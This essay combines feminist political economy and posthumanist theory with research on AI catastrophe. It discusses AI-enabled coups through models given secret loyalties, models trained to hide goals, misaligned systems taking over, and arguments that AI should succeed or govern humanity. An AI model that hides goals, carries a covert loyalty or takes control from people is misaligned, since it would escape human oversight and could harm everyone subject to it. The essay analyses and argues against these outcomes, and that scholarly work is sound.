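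Structural critiques and accounts of gradual disempowerment differ on ownership. O'Neill and colleagues propose treating AI as a commons, and Marxist feminists would generally want workers and communities to own it. A safety researcher could support that too, but would worry that a cooperative facing competition might hand its decisions to AI just as a private company would. Kasirzadeh's main proposal would not change who owns AI. Separate bodies would monitor different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do, while a central authority oversaw the most advanced systems.

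So the two accounts share some remedies, mainly those that slow the handover to AI and keep people able to refuse it. Structural critics could also improve the details of these remedies. For example, a law requiring a human official to decide every benefit claim would preserve very little human influence if the official had to decide 400 claims a day and lost pay for disagreeing with the software.

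## Can feminist political economy explain a catastrophic concentration of power?

When power becomes concentrated, somebody gains the control that everyone else loses. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could leave nearly everyone worse off without anyone having planned it. Critics of the AI industry and researchers on AI catastrophe both worry about such concentration and ask who commands the systems.

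Political economy is the study of who owns what, who does the work and who gets the proceeds. Feminist political economists also count unpaid and hidden work, and ask whether the people affected agreed to the arrangement. They can give a good explanation of how a few companies came to control AI. They have much less to say about how a ruler could stay in power with almost nobody's help, which is what could make the concentration permanent. Research on AI-enabled coups generally explains the second better than the first.

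### How a few companies came to control AI

Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, traces AI back to minerals, low-paid labour, and data about what people do and say. She calls AI "a registry of power", and asks what a system optimises, for whom, "and who gets to decide". Alignment researchers also ask what a system optimises, but Crawford looks for the answer among the system's owners rather than inside the model.

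Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, explains why AI has so few owners. She argues that the celebrated advances of the 2010s came mainly from data and computing power that a few large companies already held, rather than from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Academics who wanted to work on the most advanced systems therefore came to depend on those companies. Whittaker compares this to the US military's past influence over science, and warns that the public could lose vital knowledge about the harm AI does and who suffers it.

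In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) updated this account for the AI Now Institute. Newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had looked as if they might disrupt the market, turned out to rely on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money and computing power. Brennan and colleagues write that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us", for example by employers and immigration authorities, and that the people assessed with it usually can't opt out.

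They also thought the boom was a bubble. OpenAI had lost $5 billion, yet investors valued it at $300 billion. Their claim that AI systems fail at basic tasks fits poorly with the mathematical results of 2026. But they meant their argument about power to hold "whether or not the technology even works well", since the cloud companies would keep their data centres and customers if the boom ended.

The journalist Karen Hao makes a similar case in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took resources that weren't theirs, paid people little to work on them, and said they were doing it to benefit humanity. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, extend the argument to the governments that are supposed to regulate the industry.

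Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. An account also has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. At its height, Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil, but the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. A critic who thinks AI companies could gain permanent power has to explain why a court couldn't break them up too.

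### Hidden work and missing consent

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has studied monopolies. The feminist contribution is easier to see where AGI is compared to the atomic bomb. In the abstract of her talk *Feminist Approaches to AI in the Age of the 'New' Cold War*, Atanasoski discusses the framing of AGI as a "New Manhattan Project", driven by geopolitical competition and the fear of annihilation. She compares this with a seemingly opposite view of AGI as an expansion of what counts as life. In her view, both hide continuing exploitation and keep gendered, racial and colonial relations in place.

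Much of the uranium for the original Manhattan Project came from a mine in the Belgian Congo. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, operated the machines that enriched it, and nobody told them what they were making. The project needed both the miners and the operators, and neither group had agreed to help build an atomic bomb. Histories of the project tend to concentrate instead on the physicists at Los Alamos.

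Researchers who worry about coups should pay attention to those operators. Their work was essential to the bomb but gave them no influence over it, because they couldn't refuse to take part in something they didn't know about. Whether workers can restrain a tyrant by refusing to cooperate therefore depends partly on what they know.

The Manhattan Project also gives some support to Atanasoski's suspicion of talk about races. It began because people feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany wouldn't, and one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason, but nearly everyone else carried on. Still, the original fear had some basis, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Similarly, Atanasoski can show what the fear of losing an AI race is used to justify, but not whether the fear is correct.

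### Should people learn about AI or fight it?

Critics of the industry disagree about what to do. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Green (2026) argue that hype is a problem mainly because it leads to "AI entrenchment", rather than because it is inaccurate. In entrenchment, the industry gains power and resources, AI spreads quickly into every sector, and the public loses its say over where the technology is going. They don't think teaching people more about AI will prevent this. They recommend "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote the hype and building enough collective power to choose another path.

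This argument still holds if the hype is true. A company whose systems really could replace most workers would be much harder to dislodge than one that only claimed they could. Someone can therefore accept Green et al.'s argument about entrenchment and also believe that AI will become dangerously capable.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give rather different advice in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, published a month later. They think protests against "AI" lump together unrelated technologies and treat them as one independent agent, which is how the companies like to present them. The anti-AI posters they describe show everything from killer robots to statistics on chatbots' water use. They want people to name the system they object to. For example, a large language model and a small, efficient program can both help detect breast cancer, but the large language model uses far more energy.

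They also worry that fear of an all-powerful AI leads to rules that favour the leading companies. If a licence cost $10 million, a company that spends $10 billion a year would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would lose half its money. A government can avoid this by exempting smaller developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required reports only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Luccioni and LaCroix object that this threshold was out of date almost immediately, but that is a reason to keep revising such thresholds rather than abandon them.

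They have less evidence that protesters strengthen the companies. They don't compare places with and without protests, and some of their own examples suggest the opposite. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily stopped the construction of data centres amid public opposition and worries about local resources. A construction ban works even if the protesters don't understand AI. Knowing more about the technology helps people choose a target, but it doesn't guarantee that they will win the vote.

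### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency.

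AI could remove this check if an army or a government replaced its staff with systems loyal to one leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is doing the same. No one has to be planning a coup yet when the developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which comes first.

The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive whose company used AI to develop its next models could tell the AI to make them loyal to the executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, and the army might eventually buy some of them. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that building such a loyalty into a prominent model would still be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work and somebody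 would probably notice. It would be much easier if AI systems did the work.

A few people might also have exclusive access to the best systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. That delay would matter more if AI automated AI research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance of three years' progress in the four months after AI research becomes fully automated.

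They also estimate the size of a possible AI workforce. By 2030, they expect the largest AI company to have the equivalent of about 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the company might use 40% of that capacity, or roughly 10²³ operations per second in total. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion AI workers. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even a million is close to the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces.

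Replacing people with AI could make a coup plot much less likely to be exposed. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI systems replace all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so their decisions aren't independent, and coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, but a leader who needs fewer people still has fewer chances to be betrayed.

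The calculation assumes that the AI systems never refuse. If they were all copies of one model, they would probably all refuse or all obey, so much would depend on how its developers had trained it.

### When alignment makes domination easier

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that well-aligned AI could itself be catastrophic. To carry out their plans, would-be dictators need AI systems that follow their instructions.

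This danger could outlast the danger of a runaway system. The risk of misalignment should be much lower once engineers know how to align AI systems, but someone could abuse an obedient system for as long as it exists. Even if its present operators are trustworthy, the next ones might not be.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this is a trade-off rather than an inescapable dilemma. In principle, people could align AI in ways that don't help anyone misuse it, but many current techniques plausibly do help. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup. That would restore something like the soldier's refusal, on a very large scale if every copy of the model refused.

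A system that can refuse a president might also refuse an engineer who is trying to correct it. The two kinds of refusal can be partly separated. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd can still hand over his rifle when an officer tells him to, and an AI system could likewise decline to act without resisting shutdown or retraining. But then a president who wanted the system's help would order someone to retrain it until it stopped refusing. The protection therefore depends on who is allowed to retrain the model and whether anyone else would find out. Crawford's question about who gets to decide matters at least as much here as it does in a warehouse.

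### What each account leaves out

Researchers on catastrophe have considered corporate power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that companies could use AI to drown out citizens' voices. But their analyses tend to begin with a handful of companies already in the lead. Davidson and colleagues note that, by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on one difficult science test, and they expect rising costs, faster progress and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading developers. Whittaker and AI Now add a history of who supplied the data, who rents out the computing power and who gave up bargaining power. That history can help with prevention because it suggests where a government could still intervene, for instance by stopping a cloud company from favouring its own models.

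Whittaker also helps explain why secret loyalties might go undetected. Davidson and colleagues fear that outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were checking, or too little access to its models. If the only researchers with the right equipment work for the company or rely on it for funding, there may be no independent auditor. Whittaker was writing about critical scholarship, not hidden goals in military robots, but the same lack of independence causes both problems.

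The critical account explains little about a world in which people's labour is no longer needed. Crawford sets aside the debate about whether robots will replace humans and studies surveillance and the pace of work instead. Brennan and colleagues call worker organising "the clearest path" to protecting people and institutions, and it has worked before. In 2018, while Whittaker was helping to organise Google's staff, thousands of employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. If AI had been writing the software, there would have been far fewer employees to object.

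Davidson and colleagues say little about power acquired legally. In a footnote, they mention but do not analyze a path to power in which an AI company "outgrows" the state. Suppose the company starts with 5% of a country's output and grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 2%. It would produce half of the country's output after about 12 years and 90% after about 21. It could buy control of most of the country's resources without using violence or breaking any law.

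Feminist theorists have a good reason to call this domination anyway. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), the political theorist Carole Pateman argued that a contract can put one person under another's command even when both sign freely. Her main examples were marriage and employment. For much of the nineteenth century, an Englishwoman who agreed to marry lost control of most of her property to her husband, and it would be odd to call this harmless because she consented. A town that sells its water rights to the region's last large employer has also signed a contract. Someone who looked only for illegal seizures of power would miss both cases.

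Feminist economists could also improve estimates of when a ruler would no longer need other people. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and might eventually cost less than $1. A complete list of the people a ruler depends on would include those who clean the filters in the cooling system, cook for the technicians and look after their children. If robots can't do those jobs, the ruler still needs people, even if the best models are very good at military strategy.

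### The data centres of 2026

Luccioni and LaCroix cite industry research on the share of the world's data-centre capacity owned by the largest operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, and by specialised AI operators such as xAI. Their combined share rose from about 22% in 2018 to 48% in 2025, and the researchers project that it will exceed two-thirds by 2031.

A feminist political economist would ask who agreed to this. In polls, most Americans oppose building more data centres. Some companies burn gas for power next to their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection. When xAI did this at its Colossus 1 data centre, local people protested about the pollution and the dispute went to court. Brennan and colleagues add that local governments give data centres billions of dollars in tax exemptions, money that could have paid for teachers, roads and libraries.

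Someone worried about coups would use the same capacity to estimate how many AI workers a company could run, and would ask who can give those workers orders. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta while owning a much smaller part of the company, so the other shareholders can't outvote him.

The gas turbines matter on both accounts. A company that makes its own electricity has less need to bargain with the local utility today. It would also remove the utility's staff from the groups who could stop the machines during a coup by refusing to work.

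These figures fall far short of showing that a catastrophe is likely. Competing companies share the capacity, and they use much of it for ordinary purposes such as email and video. A company that owns a data center also can't necessarily control the models its customers run there. For a coup to happen, someone would have to gain exclusive control of enough of the best systems, and the courts, rival companies and the army would all have to fail to stop them. The bans on construction in San Francisco and elsewhere show that at least one way of correcting the companies still worked in 2026.

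### Does anyone stay in control?

Analysing AI in terms of power can involve assuming that someone stays in control of it. The software engineer Duncan (2026) is explicit about this in *Who Owns the Machines?*, worrying about cheap AI-powered hacking and a handful of companies using fear to lock everyone else out, but putting extinction by AI in the same category as a planet-killing asteroid. Crawford similarly describes AI as designed to serve "existing dominant interests". A badly misaligned system wouldn't serve those interests for long. Its owners would be in much the same position as everyone else, and nobody could predict what the system would do from knowing who owned it.

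Research on coups can make this mistake too, but Davidson and colleagues consider the possibility that a leader might seize power with AI systems that only seemed loyal, and rule until the systems took over. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about their work, explains that a coup would make it easier for the systems to take over, because the leader has to trust the AI in order to seize power and can't easily use humans to keep it in check. Roman emperors had a similar problem with the Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect them but killed several of them.

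Defenders of power analysis can reply that concentration helps to produce misaligned systems, because companies that expect the winner to take everything will cut corners. Suppose two companies are level, and one is considering six months of extra safety tests that would reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 30%. If the winner gets $60 billion and the loser gets $40 billion, the tests reduce the company's expected payoff from $50 billion to $46 billion, a cost of $4 billion. If the winner gets all $100 billion, the tests reduce it from $50 billion to $30 billion, a cost of $20 billion. A company that valued the tests at $10 billion would run them only if the prize were shared.

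The reply is therefore right that the prospect of a monopoly makes a race more dangerous. But a company that already had a monopoly could take its time, at least if no foreign rival was close behind. The reply also explains only why a company might skip the tests. We would still need an account of how training works to explain why its model had a bad goal.

Concentration can also worsen the effects of misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections. A fault in one company's model could therefore appear in many businesses at once.

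Increasing the number of companies would make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but could also add competitors to the race. Putting all development into one project could end the race within a country, but would give its leader an enormous advantage. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that overreacting to the dangers of AI could help entrench a totalitarian regime. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

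The number of companies is a poor guide by itself, because it leaves out how each one makes decisions. If five companies each answered to one person, they could end up in a race, and each of those five people could be in a position to attempt a coup. A single project would be less dangerous if several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could retrain its models or give them new powers, and if enough of its human staff knew what the models were for.

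## If humans are not the centre of value, why prevent their disempowerment?

People who worry about AI-enabled coups take it for granted that most people should keep some control over their future. Critical posthumanists have spent decades arguing against the special importance of human beings, so it isn't obvious that they can agree. Someone might argue against them as follows:

1. Critical posthumanists deny that human beings have special moral standing.
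2. The only good reason to stop AI from disempowering humanity is that human beings have special moral standing.
3. So critical posthumanists have no good reason to stop it.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is true only in a weak sense and its second is false. Posthumanists object mainly to one group ruling over everyone else, so they have reasons to resist rule by machines too. Those reasons are weaker if the machines are sentient and kind.

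### What posthumanists deny

"Special moral standing" could mean that humans matter more than anything else, or just that they matter in their own right. Posthumanists deny that humans matter more than everything else, but very few deny that humans matter. Someone can think that Londoners are no more important than other people and still think it would be wrong to take away Londoners' votes.

Braidotti writes from a self-declared assumption of "technophilia" and favours transforming the human. She objects to companies that talk about a single "humanity" their products will enhance, because this hides who will get the enhancements and who will choose. She wants participation, consultation, regulation, and alternative AI systems run by communities. She would have no reason to ask for these if she didn't mind people losing their influence. She is thinking of Elon Musk and other company owners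 rather than an AI system that resists its makers, but such a system would be no more accountable than those owners are.

The Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter argued in 2003 that European thinkers had taken one kind of human being, whom she calls "Man", and treated him as if he were the human being in general. People who didn't fit the description, such as enslaved Africans, then counted as less than fully human. Wynter objects that too few people have had human standing, so it would be strange to conclude that nobody should have it. She adopted the poet Aimé Césaire's hope for a humanism "made to the measure of the world".

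In her later book *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), Haraway asks people to "make kin" with the other mortal creatures on a damaged planet, and jokes that she is a "compostist" rather than a posthumanist. She hopes the human population will fall to two or three billion over a couple of centuries while people's lives get better. Anyone who wants as many people as possible to exist would dislike that, but a smaller population could still govern itself.

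In *Bacteria to AI: Human Futures with Our Nonhuman Symbionts*, Hayles wants people to give up the idea that they dominate the planet, but she still expects them to have a future on it. Her metaphor also allows for harmful relationships. Symbionts are organisms that live in close association, and biologists often count parasites among them, such as the tapeworm, which benefits from the relationship while its host does not.

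### An Earth without humans

The philosopher Patricia MacCormack goes much further in *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), where she recommends human extinction. Alexander's hostile review, *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack*, quotes her central demand: "It is time for humans to stop being human."

In Anglia Ruskin University's *Book advocates embracing human extinction*, MacCormack rejects mass death, genocide and eugenics, and asks only that people stop having children because of the damage humans have done to the Earth and its other inhabitants. The people already alive would care for each other, other animals and the planet, which she calls "an activism of care", and the Earth would eventually thrive without humans.

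Philosophers who study extinction distinguish the process of dying out from the later state in which there are no people. Some think only the process can be bad, because afterwards nobody is left to suffer or miss anything. MacCormack thinks the absence of people would be an improvement. Others think it would be a further loss, and perhaps a far greater one. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference in badness between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone would be greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Around the same time, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. Eight billion deaths would be less than 0.002% of that number.

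They disagree about what would be wrong with everyone freely choosing not to have children. But they would all condemn an AI system that killed everyone, because it would cut eight billion lives short. People can therefore agree to prevent a violent takeover without agreeing on whether humanity should last forever.

MacCormack's plan also requires people to stay in control for a long time. If births stopped tomorrow, the last people would die more than a century from now, and someone would have to shut down more than 400 nuclear reactors before then. People who had lost their influence to AI could do this only if the AI let them. If an AI system had persuaded everyone to give up having children, MacCormack would need to know whether it had used good arguments or manipulation. So even a supporter of human extinction has reasons to prevent human disempowerment.

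### Whose world would end?

The literary theorist Claire Colebrook asks whose world people want to save. According to Combined Academic Publishers' description of her book *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?*, she argues that disaster films promote the right of privileged people to rebuild the world, and she doubts that a world built on exploitation is worth saving. In the abstract of a related lecture (Simon Fraser University, 2019), she mentions "runaway artificial intelligence" among the threats that seem to lie behind such films, but she thinks the films help people avoid thinking about extinction.

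Colebrook deliberately blurs the difference between the end of the species and the end of a way of life. In the interview *Extinction and the Anthropocene* (Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022), she says that accepting that "this world will end" would be the first step to living well, since people could stop trying to save the banks and the stock market. Her interviewers ask why people wouldn't live more recklessly instead, and whether facing extinction would mean the same thing to a Harvard philosopher and a Bangladeshi peasant with five children.

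Their second question shows why the blurring is unhelpful for thinking about AI. The peasant might lose very little if the stock market disappeared, but she would lose everything if a misaligned system killed her children. Colebrook's suspicion is still useful when somebody proposes to save "the world" from AI, because a plan that kept everyone alive but left them at the mercy of a few companies would not save much for the peasant.

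Bennett and colleagues also raise an objection from the philosopher David Wood, who imagines the head of a fossil-fuel company hiring a posthumanist lawyer to argue that responsibility is shared and "hybrid". Colebrook replies that a real executive would be more likely to blame the shareholders. She adds that convicting a few villains lets everyone else ignore how they benefit, for example through their pensions. She is right that many people benefit, but the executive had far more power to stop than someone with a pension did.

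### People who want AI to take over

*The People Cheering for Humanity's End* compares ecological thinkers who reject humanity's role as "Earth's protagonist" with transhumanists, who glorify reason and technological progress. Successionists are closer to the transhumanists. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel says they see AI as our "rightful heir". They think AI systems could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values.

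Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is one of the most prominent people to argue that we should accept AI succeeding humans. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that this succession is inevitable, that the machines might "displace us from existence", and that we shouldn't resist. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that our understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that people like Sutton were playing dice with humanity's future and that this should be a crime.

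Inevitability is a weak reason not to resist disempowerment. Everyone dies eventually, but people still wear seat belts. Sutton's better argument is that our minds are what matters about us, and they could continue in another form.

Successionists aren't the only people who might want biological humans to disappear. The main dispute is about who the successors should be.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many transhumanists reject successionism because they want to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. Torres distinguishes the "replacement view" that posthumans should take our place from the "coexistence view" that ordinary people could live alongside them, and thinks coexistence is totally implausible because posthumans would find us useless and in the way.

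A species can be protected even if it does nothing for the economy. New Zealanders, for example, protect a few hundred kākāpō, a flightless parrot. But conservation workers decide which islands the birds live on and manage their breeding, so the example offers more hope that humans would survive than that they would govern themselves.

Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, also decentre the human. *Unpicking Extinction* describes them as having no bias in favour of humans and wanting to maximise intelligence in the cosmos, with a definition of intelligence that seems to include capitalism. Whether someone who doesn't put humans first should resist an AI takeover therefore depends on what else they value.

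### Domination is wrong whoever suffers it

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as subjection to someone else's power to interfere in your life at will, whether or not they use it. The victim needn't be more important than other creatures, or even human. Many posthumanists criticise human supremacy because people have this kind of power over other animals and have used it badly. Giving an AI system the same power over people would add another case of domination without ending the first.

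This reason also applies to AI systems that can suffer. If domination is wrong no matter who is dominated, people may wrong a sentient AI by owning it, retraining it and switching it off at will. Some of the people most worried about extinction take this seriously. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses sympathy with readers who would feel betrayed if humans made thinking, feeling machines and then enslaved them. It calls the supposed battle between human and non-human interests an illusion.

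Some conflict remains, because engineers may need to restrain a system before they know whether it is dangerous or sentient. A health authority can quarantine a traveller for two weeks without owning her, as long as it has good evidence of a risk, looks after her and lets her challenge the decision. A posthumanist could accept an off switch on similar terms, and would have a strong reason not to build sentient AI until somebody had worked out the terms.

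### Other species would be in danger too

An AI system that did not care about people would probably not care about other species either. If it sought resources for some unrelated goal, it would compete with those species for land, water and energy.

Suppose that AI systems ran an economy on nuclear power and increased the world's energy use by 10% a year. After 47 years they would use nearly 90 times as much energy as people do now. Almost all of it would end up as heat, adding more than three watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with just under four from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The heat could kill frogs even if the systems had nothing against them, and the systems might not slow down until it threatened their own machines.

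So MacCormack should not expect a misaligned AI to leave behind the thriving Earth she hopes for. But people aren't obviously better guardians of other species. They slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, which an AI system would not need to do. If it took control and merely closed the farms, most of those animals' successors would never live in cages. Concern for other species is therefore a strong reason to prevent an indifferent system from disempowering humans, but a weak reason to prevent one that cares about animals from doing so.

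### Successionists keep the old ranking

*Posthuman Affirmative Business Ethics* summarises the ecofeminist philosopher Val Plumwood's argument that Western thinkers have treated mind, culture and masculinity as active and human, and their counterparts, body, nature and femininity, as passive and therefore controllable. This has helped to justify mastery over both women and nature.

Sutton's phrase "meat humans" fits the pattern because it treats the body as dispensable. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes a post in which Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. This view makes humans a means to somebody else's greater purpose, as "Man" once made animals and colonised peoples.

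Posthumanists therefore have good grounds for rejecting successionism. Successionists still believe that the most intelligent beings should rule, and have only replaced humans with AIs in that role. Samuel's article calls for "a new humanism" to oppose them, but posthumanists can oppose them without one.

This argument works best against people who would build a successor on purpose. A misaligned system might disempower everyone just to stop them from interrupting its work, without relying on any theory about minds and bodies. Posthumanists would then need one of their other reasons for opposing disempowerment.

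### Who are "we"?

People who warn that AI could destroy "us" seldom say who that includes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli compares two theories of what we are. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, while on the psychological approach each of us is a mind, which may depend on a body without being identical to it. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your memories went with it, many people would say you had moved too.

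The choice between animalism and the psychological approach affects what counts as extinction. Under animalism, no computer can be one of us, but under the psychological approach, a sufficiently similar artificial mind might be. In that case, "we" wouldn't necessarily have died out in a world that contained only such minds. Sutton seems to rely on something like this. Some definitions of existential risk also allow for it. Bostrom's refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

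These definitions are broad so that they can include descendants of a different species. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage leads our descendants to evolve into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and appreciates most of our culture. It would be odd to call that our extinction, so researchers need a definition of "we" that includes such descendants but excludes dangerous AI.

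Whether an AI system is dangerous is a poor test of whether it counts as one of us, though, because tyrants are dangerous and human. An AI system could also count as one of us and still have no right to replace the rest. If one nation killed everyone outside its borders, humanity would survive, but the killing would still be an atrocity.

### Safety goals that don't centre on humans

*Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*, a proposal on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, starts from a practical problem: if superintelligent systems keep redesigning themselves, there is no particular reason why the goals people gave them should survive. It suggests that it might be better to find goals the systems would have their own reasons to keep.

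One such goal is for AI systems to avoid destroying themselves. Discoveries in physics might lead to weapons or experiments that could wipe them all out, so they would need to cooperate and check each other's riskier plans. Another goal is to protect "all sentient beings". Suppose only a privileged group is protected, and each redesign has a 1% chance of changing the rules so that a particular member loses protection. After 100 redesigns, there is about a 63% chance that this member has lost it. A sentient AI that wanted to last would be safer under a rule that protected every sentient being, including humans.

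The proposal includes two caveats. The systems might not be sentient, and the proposal doesn't cover the transition to superintelligence, when people could be especially vulnerable. Another problem is that the most powerful systems, if they write the rules, can make their own risk of exclusion very small. Humans, for example, have kept chickens for thousands of years without worrying that they might be treated the same way.

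*Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) addresses a future AI directly, with arguments for preserving humanity and its ecosystem that are meant to appeal to the AI's own interests. Like the proposal to protect all sentient beings, the letter counts against the second premise, because it gives reasons to preserve humans that don't assume humans are special. But a superintelligence could accept every argument in the letter and preserve people without leaving them in control, as conservationists do with kākāpō.

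### If the successor is sentient and kind

Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Some people in the AI industry hope for this, or at least expect it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes "handover", in which people survive but a benevolent AI decides civilisation's future. A developer at a leading AI company told Teslo that this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were satisfied it was fully aligned.

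AI companies don't generally advertise a handover to AI as their plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the idea, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts that he means it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most companies have no better plan, even though they know that people don't want a handover. Mowshowitz considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligent AI.

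If the AI really is kind and sentient, concern for other species is no longer a reason to keep humans in charge. It might even be a reason to replace them, since a kind AI could close the factory farms. The objection to mastery is weaker too, because a kind AI wouldn't treat people as raw material. But it would still rule because of its superior mind, which is how "Man" justified ruling over everyone else.

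The objection to domination is the strongest reason that remains if humans are not the centre of value. Pettit illustrates it with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald adores his wife, Nora, and usually lets her do what she likes. But law and custom allow him to stop her whenever he chooses, so her freedom depends on his mood. A kind AI would be unlike Torvald if people could overrule or dismiss it, but then they wouldn't have lost control. Teslo asks how most of humanity could consent to a handover. Even a unanimous vote would bind people not yet born, unless they could reverse it.

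Domination by an AI might still be justified if it saved enough lives. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa, and a scholar who cares about marginalised people can't ignore a ruler that would prevent all these deaths. But supporters of handing power to an AI would have to show that it needs to rule to do this, when it could perhaps design a vaccine and leave governments to distribute it. They would also have to explain how anyone could be sure the AI was kind, since a system seeking power would have good reason to appear kind.

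The hardest case for posthumanists is one in which nobody rules. Suppose people decide, freely and without manipulation, to stop having children, and kind, sentient AI systems outlive them and take good care of the Earth. Nobody dominates anyone, other species do well, and no one has claimed a right to rule. None of the three reasons counts against this outcome, and MacCormack might welcome it.

Someone who still thinks human disempowerment would be a loss could turn to the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that it would be better to remove us. He thought it would make sense to ask a human who agreed with them, "Which side are you on?" Williams didn't think humans were important to the universe, but he thought they could still be loyal to one another, much as parents care especially about their own children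 without believing them to be the best children in the world.

Posthumanists could accept an appeal to loyalty to humans more easily than a claim to human supremacy, since they already stress that everyone sees the world from a particular body and place. A mother may rescue her own child from a fire first, but she may not steal another child's medicine. Similarly, loyalty to humans could justify wanting humanity to continue, but not mistreating a kind and sentient AI because it isn't human.

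## What have scholars who join the two concerns proposed?

People can want to keep control of AI for different reasons, without agreeing on whether human beings are special. Several scholars who take both structural critiques and catastrophic risk seriously have tried to turn this shared aim into recommendations. Some want limits on what AI systems may do without a person involved, while others want to broaden AI safety research or get two quarrelling groups to cooperate. In 2026, politicians and campaigners went further and called for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

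Most of these proposals would slow AI systems that act against human intent. They would do less about gradual disempowerment, and some could even help a small group hold power. Some critics also refuse to join the alliance.

### Limiting what AI systems can do alone

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the most concrete proposal, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months later. Margaret Mitchell had also co-led a team at Google with Gebru and co-written the "stochastic parrots" paper, so critics of the industry have reason to listen to her.

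They put AI agents on a scale of five levels, according to how much the model controls. In a bank's complaints department, the levels might look like this:

1. The model drafts a reply, and a person decides what to do with it.
2. The model decides whether a complaint goes to the fraud team or the refunds team.
3. The model picks one of the bank's tools, such as issuing a refund, and fills in the amount.
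4. The model keeps taking steps until it judges the complaint settled, but it can use only the tools the bank gave it.
5. The model writes and runs new programs, so it can do things that nobody at the bank provided for.

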